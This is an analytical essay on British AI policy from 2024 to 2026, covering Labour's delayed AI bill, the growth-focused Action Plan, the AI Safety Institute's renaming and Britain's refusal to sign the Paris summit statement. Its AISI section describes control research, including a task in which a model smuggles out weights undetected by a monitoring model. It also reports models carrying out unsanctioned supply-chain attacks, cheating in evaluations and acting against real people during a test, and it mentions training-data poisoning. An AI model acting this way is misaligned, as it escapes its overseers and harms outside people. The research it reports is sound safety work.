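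Two texts can also use the same term with different meanings. In the International AI Safety Report, as Opinio Juris describes it, "systemic risks" include disruption to the labour market, environmental damage and loss of privacy, while loss of control comes under malfunctions. The AI Act uses the term only for the most capable models, where it can include loss of control. A program that counts phrases would record agreement between the two texts, so a human coder would have to read the definitions and the actions each text sets out for companies or governments.

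Finally, similar policies are not proof of influence. Holzinger and Knill list five causes of convergence:

- A more powerful government or institution can impose a policy.
- Governments can harmonise their policies by accepting the same legal obligations.
- They can adjust their rules to compete for business.
- They can learn from or imitate each other.
- They can respond separately to the same problem, as people open their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm.

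Harmonisation is unlikely to explain much of the convergence without a treaty, since the AI Act does not bind the British government. Imitation and common pressure are harder to tell apart, because both can produce the same words at about the same time. British and EU officials also talk to each other often, so a record of meetings is not enough to show that one side imitated the other.

Other countries can serve as a control group. *When Politicians Talk AI* found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures it studied after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. But American politicians stressed defence, Singapore's stressed innovation and the workforce, and the EU's stressed ethical governance. If the United States and Singapore start naming a risk at the same time as Britain and the EU, the technology itself is the more likely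 cause. If only Britain and the EU start naming it, one soon after the other, the case that one influenced the other is much stronger.

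## Labour's promised AI law and its growth policy under Starmer

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising an AI law, whereas Conservative ministers had said only that Britain would eventually need one. In Labour's manifesto chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth* (Labour Party), the party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The party gave safety as the purpose of the rules but named no particular danger from powerful models. The pledge comes shortly after promises to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to new data centres, and next to a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office that would speed up approvals.

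According to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Labour had earlier planned to make big technology companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to require frontier developers to release their safety data. The manifesto included neither detail.

The wording became weaker again after the election. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out, lists the laws a government intends to pass. On 17 July 2024 King Charles said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The pledge no longer included the word "binding" or mentioned safety. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets after most of the legislative pledges,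 but not after the one on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme contained more than 35 bills but that the government did not propose a specific law on AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave more detail nine days later in a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). The law would put AISI on a statutory footing with a permanent remit. It would apply to a small number of developers, create no new rules for people using AI, and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". Kyle promised a consultation "shortly". He acknowledged that advanced AI presents risks but did not specify them. He argued that the law would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and strengthening public trust.

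Kyle's proposed law was probably the closest Starmer's government came to the EU's remedy. It would have covered roughly the same companies as the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, but without any equivalent of the Act's duties on hiring tools or credit scoring.

### How the bill slipped

Kyle's consultation had not begun by January 2025. Ministers repeated that month that they would consult on a law and intended to make AISI a statutory body, giving spring 2025 as the timetable. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) said the law would help to "kickstart growth" and protect people from the critical risks of the next generation of models.

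By March, lawyers expected the AI bill to be delayed. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) linked the delay to President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who wanted AI legislation, complained that the government had sided "with the US and Big Tech".

In June, Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* gave a different reason, relying on a Guardian report quoting Kyle. The government would wait at least a year to prepare a wider bill covering both safety and copyright. That bill would have to wait for the next King's Speech, which sources expected in about May 2026. Both reasons could be true, since a wider bill takes longer to write and a government that wanted to avoid annoying Washington might have welcomed the extra time.

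Adding copyright also tied the frontier rules to one of the most difficult disputes in British technology policy, over whether companies may train models on protected work without permission. Alastair Shaw, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Law Gazette not to expect concrete copyright reform before the end of 2026.

By December 2025 the wider bill was in doubt too. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), citing Politico, reported that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had "all but" confirmed that there would be no AI bill. Ministers hoped to deal with AI harms through the Online Safety Act, and they were using an amendment to a crime bill to tackle AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They were still willing to legislate against a specific crime involving AI, but not yet to place general duties on the companies that build the models.

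In January 2026 an official said that a single bill was probably unsuitable (Hersey, *UK 'working with the community' on AI regulation, says govt official*, 2026). The government had also postponed the consultation that Kyle had promised nearly eighteen months earlier. When a parliamentarian asked for a timetable, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions and that existing rules already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, these rules include data protection, competition, equality and online safety laws.

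Narayan gave a fuller reason to a parliamentary committee, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Baroness Chakrabarti told him that several witnesses thought the best way to prevent human rights harms was to manage risk "upstream", while companies are designing and developing a system, and asked how Britain did that. He replied that ministers can regulate better when they can talk about particular risks and harms, and that existing law already applies to developers.

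Narayan's position has some merit, because a regulator can check whether a company has broken a rule about a known harm, whereas a duty to prevent harms that nobody has yet identified is difficult to write and enforce. But Conservative ministers had given a good answer in February 2024, when they explained why sector regulators can miss a flaw in a general-purpose model. Narayan's position is closer to the March 2023 white paper, and it works better for some risks than for others. Privacy and equality law can deal with a biased recruitment tool, but Parliament did not design either for a model that evades its operators' control.

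The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills touching on cybersecurity, health data, facial recognition and alignment with the EU, but no AI bill. Jones (2026) calls the omission conspicuous in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, because Labour had repeatedly committed to new AI legislation of some kind.

The Guardian reported in September 2026, after Starmer had left office, that work on compulsory testing of models before release had lapsed. Neither the manifesto nor Kyle's statement had explicitly promised such tests, but they would have given Britain powers over developers closer to those of the European Commission. That month Britain still had no general AI statute and relied on existing regulators, although a government spokesperson conceded that this might not always be enough (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*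 (2026)).

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In the same July 2024 statement, Kyle commissioned a plan for AI and economic growth, and that half of his programme went ahead. He gave the job to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, made fifty recommendations on subjects such as data centres, public datasets, skills, and the use of AI in public services. Ministers agreed to 47 outright and two in part, and answered the remaining one, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation.

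Clifford's main argument about risk was that the dangers of underinvesting and underpreparing were much greater than those of doing too much. He called this an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slows, Britain will still benefit from today's systems and from better infrastructure. If progress continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI can help shape it, while other countries will have to live with decisions made abroad. This is a reasonable argument for building data centres, but it leaves out the possibility that continued progress itself causes serious harm.

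He dealt with harm more directly in a short section on regulation. He wrote that the government must protect people, particularly marginalised groups, from the most significant risks, but "without blocking the path" to AI's benefits. He did not specify those risks there. He considered Britain's existing approach an advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions" and wanted to preserve it.

Clifford wanted the government to fund regulators' AI expertise, and departments to tell regulators to prioritise safe innovation. He also recommended that all regulators report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI, using measures such as the time they took to issue guidance or decide on licences. He suggested no equivalent measure of harm prevented. If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, he said ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance".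 This body could issue licences for trials of AI products, overriding a sector's rules, and would take on the liability if something went wrong.

Ministers formally agreed to the recommendation on annual reports but softened it. Departments would "request" reports, and only from regulators that did significant work on AI. The ministers' reply did not mention the central body. A milder form of the idea survived in the AI Growth Labs, or regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Osborne Clarke described the labs a year later as one of the government's priorities.

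In the plan, Clifford recommended that the government continue to fund and expand AISI's research on testing models, the foundations of AI safety and society's resilience. He praised AISI as the first safety institute to evaluate frontier models before their release, and valued it as a source of British influence abroad and as proof that government could recruit top researchers. He also wanted ministers to say quickly how they would regulate frontier models, and said that any rules should make it a top priority to preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built. He was probably worried that companies would cooperate less willingly once the law compelled them.

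Clifford wanted British copyright law to catch up with the EU's, to promote growth rather than to protect against AI. He thought EU law supported AI development while leaving creators some control over their work, and he recommended British rules on text and data mining that were "at least as competitive".

A month later the government signed an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Ministers announced it in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on the same day as AISI's new name. They presented the agreement as a way to improve public services and grow the economy, and said they wanted more like it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also keep working with AISI on evaluating models. Anthropic was both an economic partner of the government and a developer whose models AISI tested with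 its consent. That could give ministers a reason to avoid confronting the company, though it is not evidence that the tests became easier.

The announcement also presented security as a means to growth, because a stronger AISI would increase public confidence and get more people to use AI. Kyle made the point more firmly ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). After describing the prosperity the Action Plan was supposed to bring, he wrote that "none of that is possible" unless Britain can mitigate AI's risks.

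### Continuity or a new priority

Labour can be read as mostly continuing Conservative policy over these two years. Even the promised law was not entirely new. Slaughter and May's *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto have in common?*, written before the election, noted that the Conservative government had already suggested binding rules for the same few companies. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that Conservative ministers were working on such a law, although it treats Labour's commitment as a shift in policy.

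Before the vote, the law firm Pinsent Masons had described the Conservative model as existing regulators plus voluntary testing by AISI, and expected Labour's approach to differ because of the binding rules. Without those rules, Starmer's government kept more or less the model it had inherited. It also used some of the same language. In February 2024, the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called AI a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to transform public services in her foreword to the UK government's response on regulation. In January 2025, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in his introduction to the reply to Clifford.

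Others saw a real change. Pia Hüsch of the defence think tank RUSI said the Action Plan put growth first and moved attention away from the previous government's concern with safety and regulation, according to The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?* argues that regulators' focus has changed from regulating AI to promoting it. A commentator in PoliticsHome complained that the plan offered nothing to prevent the misuse of AI in surveillance and disinformation.

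Hüsch has the strongest case of the three. Rishi Sunak is best known in AI policy for a summit about catastrophic risk and an institute to study it, while Starmer is best known for a growth plan in which that institute was the main subject of one recommendation out of fifty. Bird & Bird's claim goes too far, since regulators kept their legal duties and ministers weakened Clifford's boldest proposals for regulators. The complaint in PoliticsHome identifies a gap in the plan, but it is weak evidence of a change because surveillance and disinformation were not central to Conservative policy after Bletchley either.

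The fate of the bill is better evidence of Labour's priorities than the tone of any document. Conservative ministers had set no date for legislation. Labour had a manifesto commitment, a large majority in the House of Commons and its own timetable, yet it delayed the law while pressing ahead with the Action Plan. This suggests that ministers put growth first when it competed with the law for their time. They may still have believed in the dangers of AI, since the reasons they gave for the delay were mostly about timing, scope and the right legal tool.

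The change also looks larger when measured from the Bletchley summit of November 2023 than from the white paper of March 2023. Starmer's government had clearly turned towards growth since the summit, but it had kept the white paper's general approach and added a much larger AISI.

The gap between British and EU remedies widened. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, before British ministers had begun to consult on theirs.

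## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

While the promised law was delayed, Britain renamed its main institution for frontier AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Critics thought it was retreating from work on bias and social harm, and some journalists thought it had also given up on loss of control. Kyle said its work would not change. AISI has since published enough to check most of these claims.

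### What ministers announced

In its press release, the UK government listed risks from chemical weapons to fraud, which Kyle would repeat in his letter to MPs, and said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI would gain a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, would help AISI assess the risks of frontier models.

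Kyle discussed loss of control in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, although the press release does not mention it. He said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He also said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which was stronger language than he used about weapons or fraud.

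Kyle also said the new name was chosen because it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and because AISI's staff were scientists who should not be deciding what counts as bias. He said the staff had found ways around the safeguards of every model they had tested. He told them to test models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies but not with the public. He assured companies that the tests were no barrier to selling their products.

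The government's wording shifted slightly over the next ten days. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach "from today". In his written parliamentary statement of 24 February, Kyle said security would "continue to be a driving principle", which fits better with his claim that AISI's work would stay the same. In both the statement and a letter to the select committee that day, he also repeated his warning about risks from the models themselves, which the press release had left out.

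### Loss of control

Two news reports about the renaming gave the wrong impression of the institute's work. As the news broke, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* went further and described an institute dedicated to countering cyber threats. A reader of the press release could easily have made either mistake.

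AISI had planned work on loss of control before the renaming. In January 2024 it advertised for someone to lead a team on the subject, according to WiredGov, with a focus on models that copy or improve themselves without supervision. A month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* said it was hiring for two more teams "to counter loss of control". The control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators and looks for ways to contain it, such as having a second model monitor the first. The alignment team tries to ensure that the model does not attempt harm at all. AISI wanted both teams because it expected containment to stop working once models became capable enough.

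The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers these subjects at length. A team working on "autonomous systems" had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a copy of another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, undetected by a monitoring model. The control team had built imitations of AI companies' own computer systems, where a misbehaving model could do the most damage.

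The control team was also working out what a company would need to show before letting a model loose inside those systems. Its example is an argument that a model cannot leak sensitive data, which depends on three claims:

- The testers got the model to try as hard as it could to leak the data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The developer's estimate of the remaining risk errs on the side of caution.

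The alignment team was thinking further ahead, about how to keep AI systems honest as they develop past human level to superintelligence. The government was paying civil servants to work on this, which strongly suggests it was still interested in loss of control.

AISI's publications since then support the same conclusion. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, tracks models' ability to replicate themselves and speed up AI research, as well as their cyber skills. A 2026 study listed on the *Updates on AISI's work* page examined whether models would sabotage safety research. Another, from September 2026, found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

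AISI also had a small loss of control in its own testing in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

### Social effects and bias

Meyer also reported that AISI was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". This is partly right. AISI's founding paper of November 2023, in which the UK government stated that both safety and security were in scope, had listed societal impacts as one of four priorities for testing. Some of those subjects survived and others did not:

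| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Announcement, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Blog posts to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, details withheld | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | In the speech, letter and written statement, but not the press release | Yes | Yes |
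| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | In the foreword only | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out | No | Not in any title or summary |

AISI does substantial work on manipulation. In its agenda, it describes experiments on whether people form emotional bonds with chatbots that leave them open to influence, and whether following a model's advice about health or relationships leaves them better or worse off. In December 2025, *Science* published AISI's large study of how models persuade people. Other AISI researchers examined whether chatbots misinform voters and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

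AISI also started a team on "societal resilience", which the agenda lists as a new activity for 2025. The team studies dangers such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets where many AI agents interact, and job losses large enough to threaten the economy. Early in 2026, alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, AISI ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. The AI Safety Institute had hired Chris Summerfield by February 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts, and he was still a research director in November 2026.

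The clear loss is work on bias and discrimination, although it is hard to tell how much of it AISI had been doing. The founding paper proposed testing models for biased outputs and building tools to find bias in training data. Meyer notes that AISI had also invited grant applications on whether AI could reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. But none of the 25 posts AISI published on its blog before the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary. Summaries leave a lot out, and one from February 2024 refers to "recent demonstrations" without giving their subjects. Still, Kyle was probably right that bias had never been central to AISI's work. His suggestion that nothing had changed was less convincing, because the government was withdrawing a public commitment.

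Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained mainly about the withdrawn commitment. He told Meyer that the narrower approach risked neglecting a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through AISI, and that it was unclear whether there was still any plan to deal with them elsewhere. Kyle partly answered this in his letter ten days later, which said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. According to the UK Parliament record, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords on the government's behalf in October 2025 that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, under rules that include equality law.

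These answers don't cover the problem in the Conservatives' example of the recruitment tool, where the bias came from the underlying model. An equality regulator can pursue the firm that uses the tool, but AISI was the only public body in Britain with early access to the underlying models and the staff to test them, and ministers had now told it to concentrate on other things. AISI could in principle return to bias, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its present remit as that of a security research body. They think it would need a political decision to widen that remit even to support the British firms that check AI products.

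### Crime, money and staff

Crime was the most obvious addition. The founding paper had mentioned cybercrime, but fraud and child sexual abuse were new priorities, and they were more a police matter than a catastrophic risk. The criminal misuse team first compiled requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. It rephrased them many times, sent them to a range of models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI admitted that these first tests covered only text and single questions. It later developed a way to measure how much models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and in December 2025 it published its approach to AI-generated abuse images. Dan Raywood, a cybersecurity journalist, mildly welcomed the new name as a chance to get government departments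 working together.

AISI added its work on crime without shrinking its other work. It had taken on 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. In its annual report, its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported over 100 technical researchers and said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year. There is little reason to credit the new name with this steady growth, since AISI had planned to expand well before February 2025.

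The grants show what AISI wanted other people to work on. Its first new scheme after the renaming was a £5 million Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* that the fund would support work on misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, and strengthening society against new threats. AISI also went ahead with the "systemic safety" grants it had opened in October 2024, announcing 20 awards in April 2025 under the heading of resilience.

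The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which AISI runs with outside partners. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. All of that money goes to work on alignment, which the February 2025 press release did not mention.

In October 2026 ministers promised AISI an additional £120 million to test models, do research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber defence schemes, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The Treasury's priorities therefore look much like Kyle's, with AI's effect on jobs added as a smaller concern.

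### The defence connection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the partnership with the defence laboratory could make Britain less secure. She argued that frontier models have security flaws, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data that a model learned in training, so armed forces that adopt them take on new risks. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models for use before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

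The government did not answer her directly. Kyle said the laboratory's job was to help assess models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. On that description, the partnership is about what an enemy could do with a model and has little to do with giving models to British forces. Outsiders can't easily check this because AISI left its dual-use work out of the published agenda.

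AISI's published work does not appear to give any company the superficial approval that Khlaaf feared. It has reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, as well as the misbehaviour of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models described above. It has also studied a weakness in her general area of concern. In October 2025 it reported, from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that attackers may be able to corrupt a model through its training data more easily than researchers had believed. But that study had an AI company as a partner, the kind of arrangement she warned about, and AISI needs the goodwill of the same companies to see their models early, so her point about independence still holds.

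### Did the word "security" protect the work?

A more favourable reading is that the institute changed its name so that it could carry on with its existing work. By early 2025, "AI safety" had become an awkward phrase in Washington. Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about it, and Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with President Trump. The institute needed American companies' models and the American government's cooperation, so it had good reason to describe itself differently. The evidence for this reading is indirect, since ministers could hardly have said this openly.

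Kyle repeatedly promised that AISI would not look into freedom of speech, although the founding paper had not listed it among AISI's priorities. The promise seems meant to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, a suspicion more common among American conservatives than among British voters.

AISI has also described its old subjects in new language. Its *Our priority research areas* describes alignment research as work to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". Most specialists would have called this research AI safety in 2023. AISI also still uses the word "safe", and in October 2026 its home page gave its aim as "safe, secure and beneficial" AI.

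A simpler explanation is that the work continued because ministers and staff thought it mattered. When the name changed, Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote at the end of the year that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). The research would have carried on under either explanation, so its continuation doesn't show which is right.

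If the new name was meant to protect AISI, it worked for a while. AISI's agenda named the US government as one of its main partners, and in July 2026 the two countries' institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Two months later, despite the new name, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI. In the UK, AISI's standing seems secure. It survived a change of prime minister, and at the end of November 2026 its directors published a letter to the new one (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

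This kind of protection also had a drawback, which makes the favourable reading quite compatible with the critics' case. Calling something a security risk helps only with subjects that people will accept as security risks. These include models that escape their operators or manipulate voters but not, at least as ministers were using the word, models that mark down job applicants because of their race. Ministers gave up that last subject.

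### Closer to the EU or further away

By the time the EU's Code came out, five months after the renaming, AISI was working on versions of all four risks the Code specifies, though it refers to chemical and biological dangers and says little publicly about radiological or nuclear ones. AISI had already named all four in November 2023, so the renaming did not bring Britain's testing programme closer to the EU's list. However, the renaming moved Britain away from the wider concerns of the AI Act, which treats discrimination as a central harm.

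The size of that move depends on which British document a researcher picks. The press release of February 2025 contains two of the EU's four risks, weapons and cyberattacks. Kyle's speech on the same day adds loss of control, and the research agenda adds manipulation. A researcher who compared the founding paper only with the press release would conclude that Britain had dropped half of the list, but the agenda still covers all four risks. Pollitt's distinction between talk and practice explains most of the difference. Ministers changed how they talked about AISI much more than AISI changed what it did. Both changed on bias, but AISI may not have had much work on it to stop.

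## Why Britain did not sign the Paris summit statement

Three days before Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name, Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The EU and all 27 of its member states signed it. This split looks like good evidence that Britain and the EU were not converging, though its strength depends on what Britain objected to.

### What the statement contained

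France and India chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from over 100 countries. Their Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is six paragraphs long. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and better-coordinated international governance. Its modest practical measures included a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory to track AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

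The statement barely mentions severe risks. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The text mentions human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection, but not weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or national security.

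A footnote in a late draft, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, may explain part of this. It limits the text to civil uses of AI, but that limit would still have allowed a sentence about, for example, a commercial chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen.

The first list of signatories had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that on 6 February every member state's delegation voted to let the Commission endorse the statement on the EU's behalf. Only Italy added a reservation. It wanted to decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because it did not yet have enough details. Italy still signed the statement, while Britain, which also complained of vagueness, did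 not.

The EU was willing to sign the Paris statement even though it left out severe risks. The EU may still have thought those risks important, since fifteen months earlier it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. China, India and Japan also signed in Paris, so the statement is weak evidence of what was distinctive about the EU's view.

### The reasons Britain gave

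A spokesperson said the government "agreed with much of" the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street gave a broader reason, telling reporters that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security" (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025)).

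Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The spokesperson did not name them, but the sustainability agreement was probably the coalition for sustainable AI, which The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* describes as a group of leading companies in the sector. So Britain did not boycott the summit, and it seems to have had no general objection to promises about the environment.

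Both complaints describe the text accurately. On governance, the final version is even vaguer than the draft. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final text they only take note of discussions in international forums. The official text does not contain the much firmer promise of "a strong, inclusive global governance framework" that the Law Gazette quotes. On governance, participants mostly commit to a global dialogue and a scientific panel that UN members had already agreed to.

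It is less clear why these gaps were a reason to refuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Signing a statement that left out national security would not have committed Britain to neglecting it. The spokesperson did not say what wording Britain would have accepted.

### Full Fact and the industry's reply

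Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, said that by refusing to sign, the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also asked for bolder action against AI-generated misinformation and said ministers were leaving technology companies to decide how to label and handle it. His disappointment makes sense, because misinformation was the one danger that the signatories had specifically promised to work on.

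Tim Flagg, chief executive of UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. He questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and was glad that British firms would keep their opportunities to work closely with American partners.

Flagg did not address misinformation or Britain's credibility. He also praised the decision for reasons the government had not given, one of which it had explicitly denied. Dudfield's case about credibility is weaker if the government was telling the truth, since a country can refuse a text for being too soft on security and still lead on safety. The government's explanation would have been more convincing if it had published the stronger wording it wanted.

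### Was security the real objection?

The government was still giving the same explanation in July 2025, when Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to Lord Effingham, who had asked about Paris in the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) repeated the February reasons almost word for word, so her letter shows consistency but is hardly independent evidence. She added that British AI legislation, which the government still intended to introduce, had to "fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

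The renaming of AISI is better evidence that the government did not invent its emphasis on security as an excuse for not signing. Ministers presumably did not plan all the changes that came with the new name in the three days after the summit, so the shift towards security must have begun before Britain declined to sign.

Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, suggests that the British remark about national security may also have alluded to China, which had signed. If so, China's signature alone was probably not the obstacle, since Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

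### Following Washington

The United States also refused to sign, and many people assumed that Britain was following it. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, in the university's *Expert Comment*, attributed the British decision partly to "strategic alignment with the US". Britain had a motive to do so because President Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time. The BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate because it wanted good relations with him as well as closer ties with the EU.

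Downing Street denied it. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. "This is about our own national interest."

The British and American governments appeared to have opposite reasons for not signing. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about governance and did not address security enough. The Americans gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that governments should put growth ahead of safety. He attacked the EU's online safety and privacy laws, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. American officials also reportedly disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", and *France's AI Action Summit*, from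 the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes their reasons as very different.

Britain and the United States gave opposite reasons for not signing, which counts against the idea that Britain copied the American position. It is still possible that British ministers found the text inadequate but would have signed it if the Americans had. Being one of two major countries to refuse is much less awkward than being the only one, especially when the other is the United States. Downing Street would have denied American influence whether or not there was any, so a denial can't settle the question.

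### Protecting growth

The third explanation is that ministers wanted to protect the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month earlier. Downing Street's phrase "opportunity and security" puts opportunity first, and Twycross promised that any British law would "minimise burden on businesses". City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* treats the refusal as a sign of the growing distance between American and European economic policy. Tasioulas thought Britain's existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's was also a factor.

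Little in the statement threatened a pro-growth agenda, though. It imposed no duties, and one of its priorities was to make innovation thrive. The government wanted many more data centres, so it might have disliked the passages on energy and market concentration. It might also have disliked a reference to protecting intellectual property, since ministers were consulting on letting AI companies train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. But the government did not cite any of these passages, and it signed a separate agreement on sustainability.

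The EU's behaviour also counts against this explanation. President Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to promise less red tape, and von der Leyen said Europe's approach would emphasise innovation. They evidently saw no conflict between these aims and signing the statement.

### New Delhi and after

Britain did sign the closing declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did the EU, the United States and China (MLex, *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework*, 2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the text as a set of voluntary principles on AI development, access, trust and international cooperation, arranged under seven pillars.

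The New Delhi text does not seem to address Britain's harder questions about national security, yet Britain accepted it. Security was therefore probably a real objection in Paris, but not enough on its own to stop Britain from signing. The most obvious difference in New Delhi was that the Americans signed, which supports the weaker version of the Washington explanation. Britain also had a different technology secretary by then, which may partly explain the change.

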